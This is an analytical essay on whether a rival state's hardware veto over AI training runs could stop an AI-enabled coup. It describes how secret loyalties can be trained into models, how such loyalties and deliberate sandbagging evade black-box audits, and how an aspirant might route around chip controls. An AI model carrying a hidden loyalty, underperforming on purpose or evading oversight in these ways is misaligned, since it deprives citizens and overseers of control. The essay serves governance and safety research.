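# Would a Rival Great Power Block an AI-Enabled Power Grab in the Other's Country?

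## What the veto is and what it would have to do

Some proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence would let great powers hold keys to one another's AI chips. The United States and China could then each block a frontier training run in the other's country by withholding approval. A frontier training run is the large computation that produces a new AI model at or beyond the current best. People who propose such a veto want it mainly to keep the peace between states. Other researchers worry that a president, or the head of an AI company, might use advanced AI to seize power at home. In principle, a foreign veto could also protect citizens from such a power grab. Whether a rival power would use it that way is an open question, and the evidence is indirect because no such veto is in force.

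Suppose an American president wants to stay in power after his last term ends. Loyal officials run the agencies, but the generals have told him that they will not help. He needs a model good enough at hacking to take over the military's autonomous weapons, and no existing model can do it. His government owns the data centre and employs the engineers, but the chips cannot start a training run of that size without digital signatures from both Washington and Beijing. His government presents the run to Beijing as a routine upgrade to a government system. To block the run, Chinese officials would have to work out what it is for, decide that they would rather see the president fail, and turn down whatever he offers for the signature.

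### Licences, keys and signatures

The fullest description of the machinery is a three-part series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", which ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned. The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor. All data to or from the AI chip passes through this second processor, which also holds a secret key. If someone breaks the seal, a tamper response wipes the key and can also burn out the chip. The second processor can require an operating licence before it lets a job run. A licence is a short message that carries an authority's cryptographic signature and permits some kind of work until a set date.

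The licence's expiry date makes a veto possible. The owner of the data centre controls what reaches the chips and could block a "stop" command from the rival, but cannot forge the signature on a new licence. Petrie and colleagues therefore regard refusal to renew a licence as the only reliable remote off-switch. Long licences delay its effect. If a licence has three months left when the rival decides not to renew it, the aspirant, the person or group attempting the power grab, can keep computing for those three months. A licence for a single training run avoids this delay if the rival objects before the run starts.

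*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes two kinds of veto. The simplest lets each bloc disable much of the other's AI hardware. A narrower version blocks only new kinds of training run that push the frontier, or new, scaled-up deployments of existing models. The paper describes the narrow veto as harder to build, which is plausible because the hardware must distinguish a frontier run from ordinary work. The broad veto would reach models that the president already has, but using it would also shut down the businesses and public services that run on the same chips, and Washington might treat that as an attack. The narrow veto does much less damage but leaves existing models running, which strongly affects what kinds of power grab it could stop.

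Then there is the number of signatures. Call a party whose approval the chips need a keyholder. With *n* keyholders and a licence that needs *k* signatures, it takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals to block a job, because only then do fewer than *k* willing signers remain. For three keyholders, say the United States, China and a European bloc, the arithmetic gives:

| Signatures a licence needs | Refusals needed to block | What China can do alone |
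|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | Stop the run |
| Any two | 2 | Nothing without a partner |
| Any one | 3 | Nothing, since Washington can sign for itself |

Petrie and colleagues mention all of these arrangements. Where a single signature is enough, the president's own government supplies it and Beijing's refusal has no effect. Yet Aarne and Petrie suggest this arrangement as a protection against abuse of power. They have in mind a government that uses the licence system to cut off someone else's computing for political ends. If any one major state can issue a licence, all of those states must agree before anyone's chips can be disabled. This prevents a malicious veto but also the useful one, because a rival can protect the other country's citizens by itself only if every keyholder must sign.

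Chips could also enforce a common set of rules that changes only if every major state signs. A refusal would then only keep the old rules in place, which is no help if they already allow the president's run. Aarne and Petrie would have each version of the rules expire, for example after three months, so a refusal could eventually lock down every chip in the system. To stop one state from holding the rest hostage, they suggest letting a single signatory, or a majority, extend the current version. They also consider accepting that risk, on the ground that AI development arguably should have the consent of everyone with a major stake in it. They think this would be more practical if the veto didn't cover chips for running finished models, particularly in critical systems.

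### What its designers want it for

Aarne and Petrie list the mutual veto among seven ways to keep one state from getting too far ahead of the others in AI. They do not expect states to use it regularly. Its purpose is to give a state that has fallen behind leverage to press the leader to slow down or share its technology. They liken it to a milder form of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in which states deter one another by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects.

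None of this is meant to protect the other country's citizens. The closest it comes is a point about largely automated militaries. According to a footnote, whoever controls the AI systems of such a military controls the country, and strong hardware guarantees could help keep it under democratic, civilian command. That benefit would come from rules about who may give orders to the machines, not from a foreign government's refusal to sign. A veto that exists for bargaining also fits poorly with the hope that its holder will simply refuse, because bargaining means consenting in exchange for something.

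None of this is close to being operational. Petrie and colleagues call the hardware a novel proposal and say several technical problems remain, though they are confident that some version is feasible. Official American policy does not favor shared control. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), in an analysis that opposes arms control for AI, describes the United States as publicly committed to winning. It notes that in 2025 the Commerce Department rescinded a rule on the spread of AI technology two days before it was due to take effect.

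The existing controls on computing power work in one direction, with Washington restricting the sale of advanced chips to China. David Feith, who argues for keeping those controls tight, calls computing power China's principal chokepoint in the AI race. Export controls govern what China can buy, but they give Beijing no control over American data centres and don't let Washington switch off chips that China already has. Beijing might not accept chips with such a switch. Lohn (2026), in testimony to a congressional commission on China, cited the commerce secretary's statement that China had bought none of the American chips that looser export rules had made available. He understood Beijing's policy to be promoting domestic suppliers even if that meant shortages. He added that the Communist Party may also fear relying on technology that foreigners could cut off in a crisis. A chip that needs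 an American signature to keep running would be such a technology.

### The power grabs in question

An AI-enabled power grab is an illegitimate seizure of control over a state by a person or small group relying on advanced AI. The two kinds that matter most here are self-coups and corporate seizures. In a self-coup, a leader in office removes the legal limits on that office, for instance by dissolving the legislature or cancelling an election. In a corporate seizure, the leaders of an AI company take power from their own government. The distinction matters for a veto because a president can apply for a foreign signature in the name of the state, while a company plotting against the state may have to apply through the officials it means to overthrow.

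Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how AI could make either kind easier. Its starting point is that even dictators depend on soldiers to fire and officials to carry out orders, and the reluctance of these people has often stopped a ruler. AI systems that obey an office-holder personally would remove that check. This could happen without anyone planning a coup from the start. In one of the report's scenarios, a military hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority when the two conflict. Later the head of state gives an illegal order, and some of the robots carry it out.

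The loyalty can also be hidden, and this route suits the head of a company better than a president. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey him, then orders them to build successors that are secretly loyal to him. Those successors pass the loyalty on to the next generation they build. Eventually the armed forces buy AI from the company or use its models to design their weapons. Military inspectors find nothing, because the systems behave normally until he orders them to act, and the company is better at hiding a loyalty than anyone else is at detecting it.

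With exclusive access, a handful of people keep the most capable model to themselves and use it to plan a takeover, break into military networks or design weapons that automated factories can build in secret. They don't need machines loyal to them in the military beforehand. They might not need to match the strength of the whole army either, since Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when other units stayed out. The president in the opening case takes this route. The routes can also reinforce one another, since a company chief with sole access to the best research model is well placed to build hidden loyalties into other AI systems without others noticing.

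All three require AI much more capable than the systems of spring 2025, when the report appeared. Loyal office AI and hidden loyalties also require governments or militaries to be using such AI in important positions, which they may start doing gradually and for ordinary reasons.

The report's remedies do include spreading decisions about AI across countries, on the model of the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain promised not to use the atomic bomb against others without each other's consent. Britain was an ally, and later work from the same organisation also focuses on allies. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) outlines a joint programme to build AI able to do essentially all economically useful work. One of its main aims is to keep the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. Half the data centres would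 be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to a kill switch in case Washington tried to take full control. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later, but the note excludes it from the founding group on the assumption that the United States would object. Part of the case for such a coalition is that few leaders of democracies want authoritarian rule, so most members could be expected to insist on checks. That reasoning does not apply to a veto held by China.

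### Illegitimate seizure in a one-party state

The reverse question is whether Washington would block a power grab in China. Asking it requires defining an illegitimate seizure of power in a country where no opposition can win office. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a critique of a proposed AI treaty, points out that independence for regulators is not really an aspiration in China's political system, let alone a fact, so the loss of independent oversight can't be the test.

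Two other tests do work. A seizure is illegitimate if the aspirant breaks the Party's own procedures for choosing and removing its leaders, or if he uses AI to make the cooperation of the Party, the army and the civil service unnecessary. If a general secretary faces removal by the Central Committee and has its members arrested by security robots that obey only him, he commits a self-coup by both tests. If the head of a Chinese AI company captures the security services through hidden loyalties, he commits a corporate seizure. Censorship and the Party's monopoly on office do not count as seizures. The removal of presidential term limits in 2018 does not count either, because the National People's Congress passed it as a constitutional amendment, although many critics saw it as a step towards one-man rule.

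The hard case is a committee that keeps voting as the leader wishes because AI surveillance has made dissent hopeless. The committee no longer checks the leader, so this is a seizure by the second test, but a foreign government would struggle to tell it from ordinary Party discipline. The stakes for citizens also differ between the two countries. A successful American veto would preserve collective rule by the Party against personal rule by one man, which is worth something, though less than preserving an elected government.

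### Four conditions for a block

Return to the president waiting for Beijing's signature. For the veto to stop him, four things have to hold:

1. *Dependence.* He cannot complete the power grab without something that the veto covers.
2. *Recognition.* The rival sees what is happening while a refusal can still make a difference.
3. *Preference.* Having seen it, the rival would rather stop him than let him go ahead.
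4. *Refusal to sell.* The rival turns down any side payment, meaning a concession in return for not using the veto.

Write *D*, *R*, *P* and *S* for these. Given that someone attempts a power grab and that the hardware works, the chance of a deliberate block is

Pr(block) = Pr(*D*) × Pr(*R* | *D*) × Pr(*P* | *D*, *R*) × Pr(*S* | *D*, *R*, *P*)

where the bar means "given that". Since no factor can exceed one, the product can never be larger than its smallest factor. Fairly good odds at each step still multiply down to poor ones: four factors of 0.8 give about 0.41, and 0.8 followed by three factors of 0.5 gives 0.10. Those figures are invented, to show the arithmetic.

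Each probability assumes the earlier conditions hold, because the conditions affect one another. A plot that needs an enormous new training run is probably easier to notice than one that needs a small adjustment to an old model. An aspirant who knows about the veto will also look for a way round it, so Pr(*D*) has to describe the plan he would choose with the veto in place, and may well be lower than the figure for power grabs in general. The formula leaves out the case where a rival refuses every frontier run and so stops a coup without noticing it. That would also end frontier development in the other country, and Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to refuse routinely.

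A veto might also work before anyone uses it. Forethought argues that many potential coup leaders may be opportunists, who would act if power came within easy reach and otherwise would not try. For a more calculating aspirant the effect depends on the stakes. Let *s* be his chance of success without a veto, *b* the chance, as he sees it, that the rival blocks him, *G* his gain from winning and *L* his loss from failing. If he simply weighs expected gain against expected loss, he goes ahead when

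(1 − *b*) × *s* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

With *s* at 0.6 and *G* equal to *L*, any *b* above one in six deters him. If the prize is worth four times the loss, *b* has to exceed two in three, and someone seeking permanent control of a superpower may value the prize even more. Much also depends on how much a refusal would hurt him. If Beijing quietly declines to sign, and nobody in Washington learns why he wanted the run, he loses little and can look for another way.

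## Which power grabs a veto could reach, and what the rival could see

The president in the opening case depends on Beijing because no existing model can take over the military's autonomous weapons. If his engineers already had a model that could, he would need only chips to run it on, and the narrow veto does not restrict those chips. Whether a veto could affect a power grab therefore depends on whether and when the plan includes a new frontier training run.

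### Where a plan needs a new frontier run

A president who wants to replace reluctant soldiers and officials with AI that obeys him personally needs a model that can do their jobs. If nobody has built one, somebody must train it, and the rival could veto that training run. But the run would probably take place years before any coup, for ordinary military or commercial reasons, and perhaps under a different president. The political step comes later, when someone decides whose orders the model follows. One of Forethought's scenarios includes no step that requires a frontier training run. A popular president announces AI systems throughout the executive branch that put his directives first and make only minimal checks on whether an order is legal. Officials resign and the press objects, but the courts let him proceed.

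A power grab may not require secrecy either. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson suggests that current law might allow the American military to program its robots simply to follow the commander-in-chief. He also thinks a leader could succeed with about a tenth of the robots secretly loyal to him, if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

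The head of a company can start the same way inside his own firm. Forethought describes a project that replaces its senior engineers with an AI system. Some staff want the system to have ethical limits beyond what the law requires, but managers argue that these would hurt productivity. The finished system will carry out any legal instruction, which could include building hidden loyalties into its successors. The company needs a frontier training run to get a system that good at engineering, but setting what it will refuse takes only a management decision and some further training.

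Hidden loyalties depend on frontier runs for a different reason. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) judge that present models lack the awareness and independence to scheme for a secret master across many situations, though they expect that models may soon be able to. An aspirant who wants such a model has to wait until someone trains one that is capable enough. An insider could then add the loyalty in the smaller rounds of training that follow the main run, where Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet the data less carefully. They also warn that senior executives can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need.

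This later training can fall far below a typical threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a fragment of text). As an illustration, further training of a trillion-parameter model on 100 million tokens would take 6 × 10¹² × 10⁸ = 6 × 10²⁰ operations, about a seventeenth of the level at which monitoring starts. Teaching a model a hard new skill such as advanced hacking could take far more computing than changing whom it serves.

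Lowering the threshold would bring more of this work under the veto, but the rival would then have to approve many ordinary jobs. Aarne and Petrie lean toward exempting small jobs instead. They discuss permanent fallback rules, which they compare to a bill of rights, that would always let chips run computations at a small enough scale. This would protect ordinary users from censorship and also allow small later training runs.

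Whether a veto could stop a power grab based on exclusive access to AI depends on whether the capability already exists. The president in the opening case needs a capability that does not exist yet, so his plan is about as vulnerable to a veto as a plan can be. If a leading company had already built a good enough hacking model, he could demand sole use of it and run more copies. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or even billions of copies of a human-level system, if such systems were as efficient as the brain. A veto over large new deployments might stop this if the rival could tell copies working secretly for the president from copies serving a growing customer base, but a veto that exempts deployment chips would not.

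| Route | Aspirant | What a refusal could stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that openly obeys a leader | President | Training the first model able to replace soldiers and officials | Deciding whose orders it follows; installing it in the army and agencies |
| AI that openly obeys a leader | Company chief | Training a model able to replace his researchers | Removing the limits on what it will do for him |
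| Hidden loyalty | President | Training the first model able to keep and act on a secret loyalty | Having insiders in a state project add the loyalty later |
| Hidden loyalty | Company chief | The same run, and each more capable successor | Adding the loyalty to a finished model; selling that model to the army |
| Exclusive access | President | Training a model with a skill that existing ones lack | Taking sole control of an existing model; running more copies |
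| Exclusive access | Company chief | Training a stronger model that he keeps to himself | Holding back a model he already has; running more copies |

The company rows somewhat overstate Beijing's role, because a company chief also needs Washington's approval. Beijing's refusal matters only if he has deceived or captured the American officials who handle his application.

In every row, what a veto could reach depends on when it takes effect. If it were in force before any model could replace soldiers or hide a secret loyalty, the rival would have at least one chance to refuse a run that the plot later depends on, though perhaps years before there was a plot to notice. Once such models existed, a new veto would miss most of what an aspirant needs. Any veto would also reach less over time, because better methods get more from the same computing power. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that runs below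 a fixed threshold could eventually become dangerous.

### What inspectors could measure

Suppose the president does need the run, and Beijing is reviewing his application. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists what outsiders could check now or fairly soon. They could check where a developer's computing power is, how much there is, and how the developer divides it between training models and running them. They could also check where the training data came from and whether the developer followed an agreed safety-testing procedure. They could not reliably verify a model's inner workings, which even its developers find hard to examine. Experts disagree widely about whether rival states could ever rely on monitoring hardware. Some estimate that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to get there, while others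 think it is impossible.

Methods for measuring scale have since improved somewhat. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) presents a power meter, mounted outside the chips, that detects the regular rhythm of training in a data centre whose operator claims to be running only finished models. Over a long run, the method caught most disguised training within a day, and it withstood many but not all forms of concealment. A few months earlier, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) had warned that power readings alone could not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that nobody had published false-alarm rates. The new meter addresses the narrower problem of detecting training hidden among other AI work.

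The applicant for a licence would probably declare the training, so Beijing would learn little by detecting it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data that pass between a cluster of AI chips and the outside world, but leaves open whether the declared work complies with the rules. Even if Beijing knew that the work complied, it would not know whom the model would serve. Two training runs could be the same size and use the same chips and nearly the same data. After one, the government might share the model with several agencies and let Congress oversee its use. After the other, the president might give access only to six loyal aides. The power readings would be identical, and the models might be too. The second run is dangerous because of who has access, and the president can choose those people after Beijing has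 signed.

Monitoring how people use the model would reveal more about its purpose. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers software that scans everything users ask a model and everything it produces, as many companies already do to catch misuse. According to the paper, it would be very hard to prove to outside inspectors that the scanning covers everything. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) surveys more than 20 methods for checking compliance with rules on models, data and code. It cautions that some checks would miss large, non-public deployments, including those for cyber attacks. The president's project would be a large, non-public deployment, so those checks could miss it.

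*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that if states do not trust chip monitoring, they might give each other a full view of every job on their AI chips or, as a last resort, switch the chips off while the rival's inspectors watch. A full view could reveal something about what the jobs are for, but Washington seems unlikely to grant it for a military hacking model, even under a president who is not planning a power grab.

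People may be a better source of information than instruments. Scher and colleagues would supplement chip monitoring with interviews of researchers, whistleblower protections and ordinary spying, and Aarne and Petrie also expect intelligence agencies to look for violations. A spy in the White House, for example, could learn things that a power meter can't show. But these sources might disappear as AI takes over research. Forethought points out that an automated weapons project would have no human staff to blow the whistle.

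Much of the evidence of a self-coup would be public. Beijing would suspect a president who was near the end of his last term, had quarrelled with his generals and suddenly wanted a powerful cyber model, even before anyone inspected any chips. The head of a company who had made its models secretly loyal to him need not give any public sign, so a rival would be much less likely to recognise his plot in time.

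### Tests for hidden loyalties

Beijing could make its signature conditional on testing the model itself. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes "confidential computing", a feature of recent chips that lets two parties run an agreed test on a secret model and learn only the result, though the Board doubts that the secrecy would hold against every state. But Beijing has to sign before the training run, when the model does not yet exist, so it could instead test the model's predecessors, or issue short licences and test partly trained versions before renewing them.

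For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of an existing language model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Further training made the models much less likely to disclose these behaviours. An automated investigator, itself a language model, then questioned each model at length and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

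The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The most useful tool, in which another model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for reading the target's internal activity were less successful than the best methods that used only its outputs. Across all tools, the average success rate on the hardest type of model was 22.2%. These figures cover all 14 behaviours, most of which are unrelated to loyalty.

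One of the other behaviours resembles a loyalty. Some models gave only positive feedback to employees of the AI company Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this in conversation. When it could make the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who claimed to work for Anthropic, and the investigator found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. So, at least in these models, the right tool can expose a bias towards particular people. But nine of the investigator's ten guesses could be wrong, and a foreign ministry deciding whether to accuse a president of plotting would need to know which one to believe.

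Hidden loyalty to an individual is closer to the case in question. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave three small models, of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, a secret loyalty to one politician. When a user already held extreme views that would benefit this politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them in about 70% of test conversations. They almost never did so with other users, or when the views would benefit someone else.

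The auditors could question the models and steer their replies, but could not look inside them. They worked at five levels of knowledge, from knowing only that models can have hidden objectives to knowing the politician and the circumstances that trigger the loyalty. Five standard techniques detected nothing unless the auditors knew the politician's name, even when they knew the circumstances. When they did know the name, the best result for any technique on the three models was 17%.

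That 17% is the success rate per attempt (5 out of 30), so an auditor who had the name and kept asking would probably see something eventually. Untrained versions of the models produced no confirmed hits in these tests. Beijing would also have an obvious name to try first, the president's. But persistence might not be enough. For other versions, in which loyalty training made up a smaller share of the total training, the techniques succeeded in at most one attempt in 30, even with the name.

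Pressing harder also produced false alarms. An automated auditor that knew both the politician and the circumstances drew out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three loyal models. But a version of the smallest model that had not been trained to be loyal gave answers that looked loyal 70% of the time. An auditor who did not know which models had been altered could easily accuse the wrong one.

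Access to the training data helped more. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate samples of the data for suspicious content. In one mixture, five of the seven samples it rated most suspicious came from the loyalty training. In the most diluted mixture, one of three did. These counts are tiny, and the researchers warn that a cleverer attacker could make the data look innocent. They did not test tools that read a model's internal activity. But the loyalties they studied were narrow and did not appear reliably in unfamiliar conversations, and a loyalty that appeared more often might be easier to catch.

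A rival state would have much less access than the auditors in both experiments, who could question their targets as they liked. Beijing might get only the results of agreed tests, which the model's owner had helped to choose. The model might also deliberately underperform, for example by concealing its skill at hacking. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which auditors who could only observe models' outputs failed to identify the ones that did this. They also describe a 2025 contest in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective, so detection is possible with the right tools, but foreign inspectors would need the American government's permission to use them. Testing would not help against a power grab based on exclusive access, because the model has no hidden loyalty to find.

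### Whether the aspirant could leave the agreement

If Beijing does recognise the plan and refuses, the president may decide to abandon the agreement. Aarne and Petrie analyse when a state would do so, using a game between two powers. Each can keep to the agreement or secretly break it. Once one side detects a breach, it abandons the restrictions too, and both race to build stronger AI. The value of mutual compliance, *U*(*C*), is set at 1. *U*(*W*) is the value of winning the race, *P*(doom) is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe for both, and *P*(*W* | *D*) is the chance that the side which broke the agreement first goes on to win. Losing and catastrophe both count as 0. A state that breaks the agreement can therefore expect *U*(*W*) × (1 − *P*(doom)) × *P*(*W* | *D*), and it does better to comply as long as

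*U*(*W*) × (1 − *P*(doom)) × *P*(*W* | *D*) < 1

As an example, they set *U*(*W*) at 1.5, assuming that states value dominance more than their present position, but not in proportion to the territory and resources it would bring. They set *P*(doom) at 0.1, partly because the median machine-learning researcher in a 2023 survey saw at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. With these values, the agreement holds while the first defector's chance of winning is below 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or about 0.74. Fast detection might keep that chance near one half.

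Aarne and Petrie treat each state as a single player with a single set of interests, but a president plotting against his own constitution has interests that differ from his state's. Their condition can be extended to cover him, though they don't do so themselves, by replacing the state's value of winning with his own. Suppose he values winning at 3, an invented figure, and everything else stays the same. He then gains by breaking the agreement whenever his chance of winning exceeds 1 / (3 × 0.9), or about 0.37. At a chance of one half, he would expect 1.35 from defecting, compared with 1 from staying in, so he should leave even though his country would expect only 0.675 from defecting and should stay.

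He need not be unusually ambitious to reach 3. The condition depends on how much better winning is than carrying on under the agreement, and a president about to lose office may value carrying on at only half of what it is worth to the country. If he values winning at 1.5, exactly as the country does, the ratio is still 3. Fear of catastrophe would have to be very strong to hold him back. With a ratio of 3, *P*(doom) must exceed two thirds before defection is a bad bet at any odds of winning. (The general bound is 1 − 1/*U*(*W*). Aarne and Petrie print it as 1/*U*(*W*), which gives the same answer only when *U*(*W*) is 2.)

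The game also fits a coup imperfectly. In the model, winning means gaining a decisive technological advantage over the other state, but the president may need only enough AI to overpower his opponents at home, and a renewed race with China would not remove him from office. His chance of success could therefore be well above the country's chance of winning the race. But he also needs engineers, officials and probably soldiers to carry out the breach, and some of them may refuse.

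The best reply is that forcing a way out would be slow and visible. If the chips themselves enforce the licence, they would still require Beijing's signature after the president announced American withdrawal. He would have to get round the controls on a large number of chips or find chips without them. Aarne and Petrie expect physical tampering to be laborious, and therefore gradual. Replacement chips would also be hard to obtain quickly, because one Taiwanese manufacturer makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. In the months this took, Congress, the courts, the generals who had already refused him and Beijing would be warned by seeing him dismantle an agreement for the sake of one training run.

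How long the warning lasts depends on the agreement's design. If it relies on inspectors and has no locks on the chips, the president can expel the inspectors and start the run the same day. Scher and colleagues concede that their methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent overt ones. To stop those, they rely on pressure such as sanctions and, if that fails, on disrupting the project. Locked chips would not guarantee a delay either, because Aarne and Petrie cannot rule out a software flaw that would free many chips at once. In the first years of locked chips, almost all of the world's existing AI chips would also have no lock, so a president might use those instead.

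Not everyone would see a withdrawal as a sign of a coup, because governments leave agreements for many reasons. The president could say, perhaps truthfully, that China was holding American defence hostage. The warning is most useful when Congress or the army already suspects him and can still act.

The head of a company has a harder time because he cannot withdraw the United States from an agreement. He must persuade the government to do it, capture the officials who decide, or evade the controls in secret. An open request would draw attention to why he wanted the training run. But if he only needs to build a loyalty into a model his company already has, he can stay within the agreement without asking for a signature.

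## What a rival would gain or lose from the other's power grab

If Beijing discovered that the US president was training an AI to help him seize power, Chinese officials would still have to decide whether they wanted him to fail. They owe nothing to American voters, so their decision would depend on what sort of America they expected to face afterwards.

### Four outcomes, seen from Beijing

| Outcome | What Beijing might gain | What Beijing might lose |
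|---|---|---|
| The lawful government continues | A rival whose habits it knows | Nothing new, though the competition goes on |
| The grab fails after long turmoil | Time to catch up while Washington is distracted | Safety, if command of American nuclear weapons is in dispute |
| The grab succeeds and leaves a weaker state | A weaker competitor | Safety, if nobody in Washington can restrain the new ruler |
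| The grab succeeds and leaves a stronger state | Very little | Possibly its independence |

On almost any view of Chinese interests, the stronger dictatorship is the worst outcome, but the order of the other three is open to dispute. A cautious leadership would probably rank the lawful government first, the weaker dictatorship second and turmoil third. A leadership concerned mainly with relative power might put the weaker dictatorship first and even prefer turmoil to the present.

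How much this disagreement matters depends on how likely the worst outcome is. Suppose Beijing scores the lawful government at 0, turmoil at −10, a weaker dictatorship at +20 and a stronger one at −100. (These figures are invented.) If it signs, the president succeeds with probability 0.6, and every failure brings turmoil. Let *q* be the share of successes that leave America stronger. Signing is then worth

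0.6 × (20 × (1 − *q*) − 100 × *q*) − 0.4 × 10 = 8 − 72*q*

and Beijing does better to refuse once *q* passes one in nine. So even a government that would enjoy seeing a weak dictator in Washington should refuse unless it is fairly sure that he would be weak.

Some historical evidence suggests that a power grab would weaken the country. Inkstick's *Civil Workshopping Part II*, an article about rebellion, cites research finding that personalist rulers, who hold power themselves and cannot be checked by a party or officer corps, tend to have ineffective armed forces. Such rulers often guard against coups by keeping potential rebels away from the capital and out of important posts, which probably makes their armies worse at fighting. But a ruler whose robots obey only him has less reason to weaken his army in this way. And if his plan depends on a new frontier training run, success leaves him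 in control of a frontier model. The plans that a veto could affect are therefore more likely than most to leave America stronger.

### Reasons to stop him

Beijing would most fear the United States gaining a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every other state. Forethought's report on coups argues that very rapid progress in AI might give one country such a lead. Whoever seized power in that country could then effectively control the rest of the world and use AI to keep pursuing their goals indefinitely. The report says the United States is at the frontier now and China might be in the future.

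Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build human-level AI might gain power over other countries. The project would have to decide whose instructions the AI should ultimately follow, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If that AI quickly produced far more capable successors, the board might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building similar systems. The note presents this as speculative and unfinished work.

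Whether anyone could gain such a lead is very uncertain. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) point out that its holder would have to keep a retaliatory attack from being disastrous, which requires several demanding technical conditions. They argue, though, that fear of such a lead could be dangerous even if the lead is impossible. A government that expected another state to destroy it might think a preventive war worth the risk, even of nuclear escalation. Refusing to sign would usually be a much less risky way to act on the same fear.

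Beijing might also worry that a usurper would be quicker to fight. Jessica Weeks, in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), compares how often different kinds of dictatorship start military conflicts. In some dictatorships, insiders can hold a leader to account for a reckless war, and civilian insiders are more sceptical of force than the officers who support a military junta. Weeks argues that nobody in a personalist regime can predictably restrain or remove an overly belligerent leader, and that the people who rise to the top of these regimes tend to have traits that make them readier to use force. Civilian dictatorships with powerful elites, by contrast, were no more belligerent overall than democracies.

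If AI lets a president govern without the cooperation of soldiers and officials, it removes the audience that Weeks's account of restraint depends on. Her point about personality is harder to apply. A man who wins an American election and then refuses to leave came to power differently from a rebel commander, and he may only want to stay in office. Most personalist dictators have also ruled countries far weaker than the United States, so their record is a rough guide to how a superpower would behave under one man.

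An attempt might frighten Beijing even if it failed. In the article *Revolution and War* (1992), Stephen Walt argues that revolutions lead to wars by changing how threatening states appear to one another. A revolution alters the balance of power, makes it harder to measure, and encourages each side to exaggerate the other's hostility. Each side also overestimates both its own vulnerability and its opponent's, so force seems necessary and likely to work. Walt thinks this fear and confidence are usually misplaced, because revolutions are harder to spread or reverse than either side expects.

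In a nuclear state, misjudgements like these could be catastrophic. If two people claimed to be US president, Chinese commanders might not know whose orders American missile crews would follow. They could mistake a precautionary alert for preparations to attack. Each claimant might also have a reason to look tough on China, to win the support of American generals.

A self-coup differs from a revolution, however, because the president is already in office, most of the state stays in place, and he has no new creed to spread abroad. Of Walt's mechanisms, the difficulty of measuring power seems to apply best to a self-coup, since outsiders would struggle to tell how much of the army and its AI the president controlled. In *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict* (2014), Jeff Colgan and Jessica Weeks argue that revolutions foster conflict partly by changing a country's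 domestic institutions, and that the danger is greater when a revolution ends in personalist dictatorship. Their argument is more closely relevant than Walt's because a self-coup could change institutions in the same way without a revolution.

*Revolution and War* (Walt, 1996) concludes that revolution almost always brings intense competition over security, and often war. Its main examples are the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions. But Walt also notes that the transformation of the Soviet Union led to conflict inside the former Soviet empire and none with the outside world. Beijing could reasonably hope that a crisis in Washington would also stay internal.

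### Reasons to let him try

A country in turmoil has less attention for its rivals and sometimes has to make concessions to them. In 1918 Lenin accepted the harsh Treaty of Brest-Litovsk with Germany, arguing that Soviet Russia was too weak to refuse. Beijing might likewise hope that a divided Washington would neglect its allies in Asia or let its lead in AI shrink.

Walt's work gives states reason not to exploit such weakness by force. He told The University of Chicago Magazine (1996) that states hoping for a "nice, two-week-long war in which the enemy collapses" can instead get something like the French revolutionary and Napoleonic wars, which lasted some 20 years. But Beijing could gain from American distraction without invading anyone, by working on its own AI and waiting.

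A Chinese government might also welcome the damage to democracy's reputation. The Communist Party has long presented its rule as more orderly than competitive elections, and it could point to an American president who used robots to stay in office, or even one who tried and failed. But this propaganda benefit would do little to make up for facing a hostile dictator with the world's best AI.

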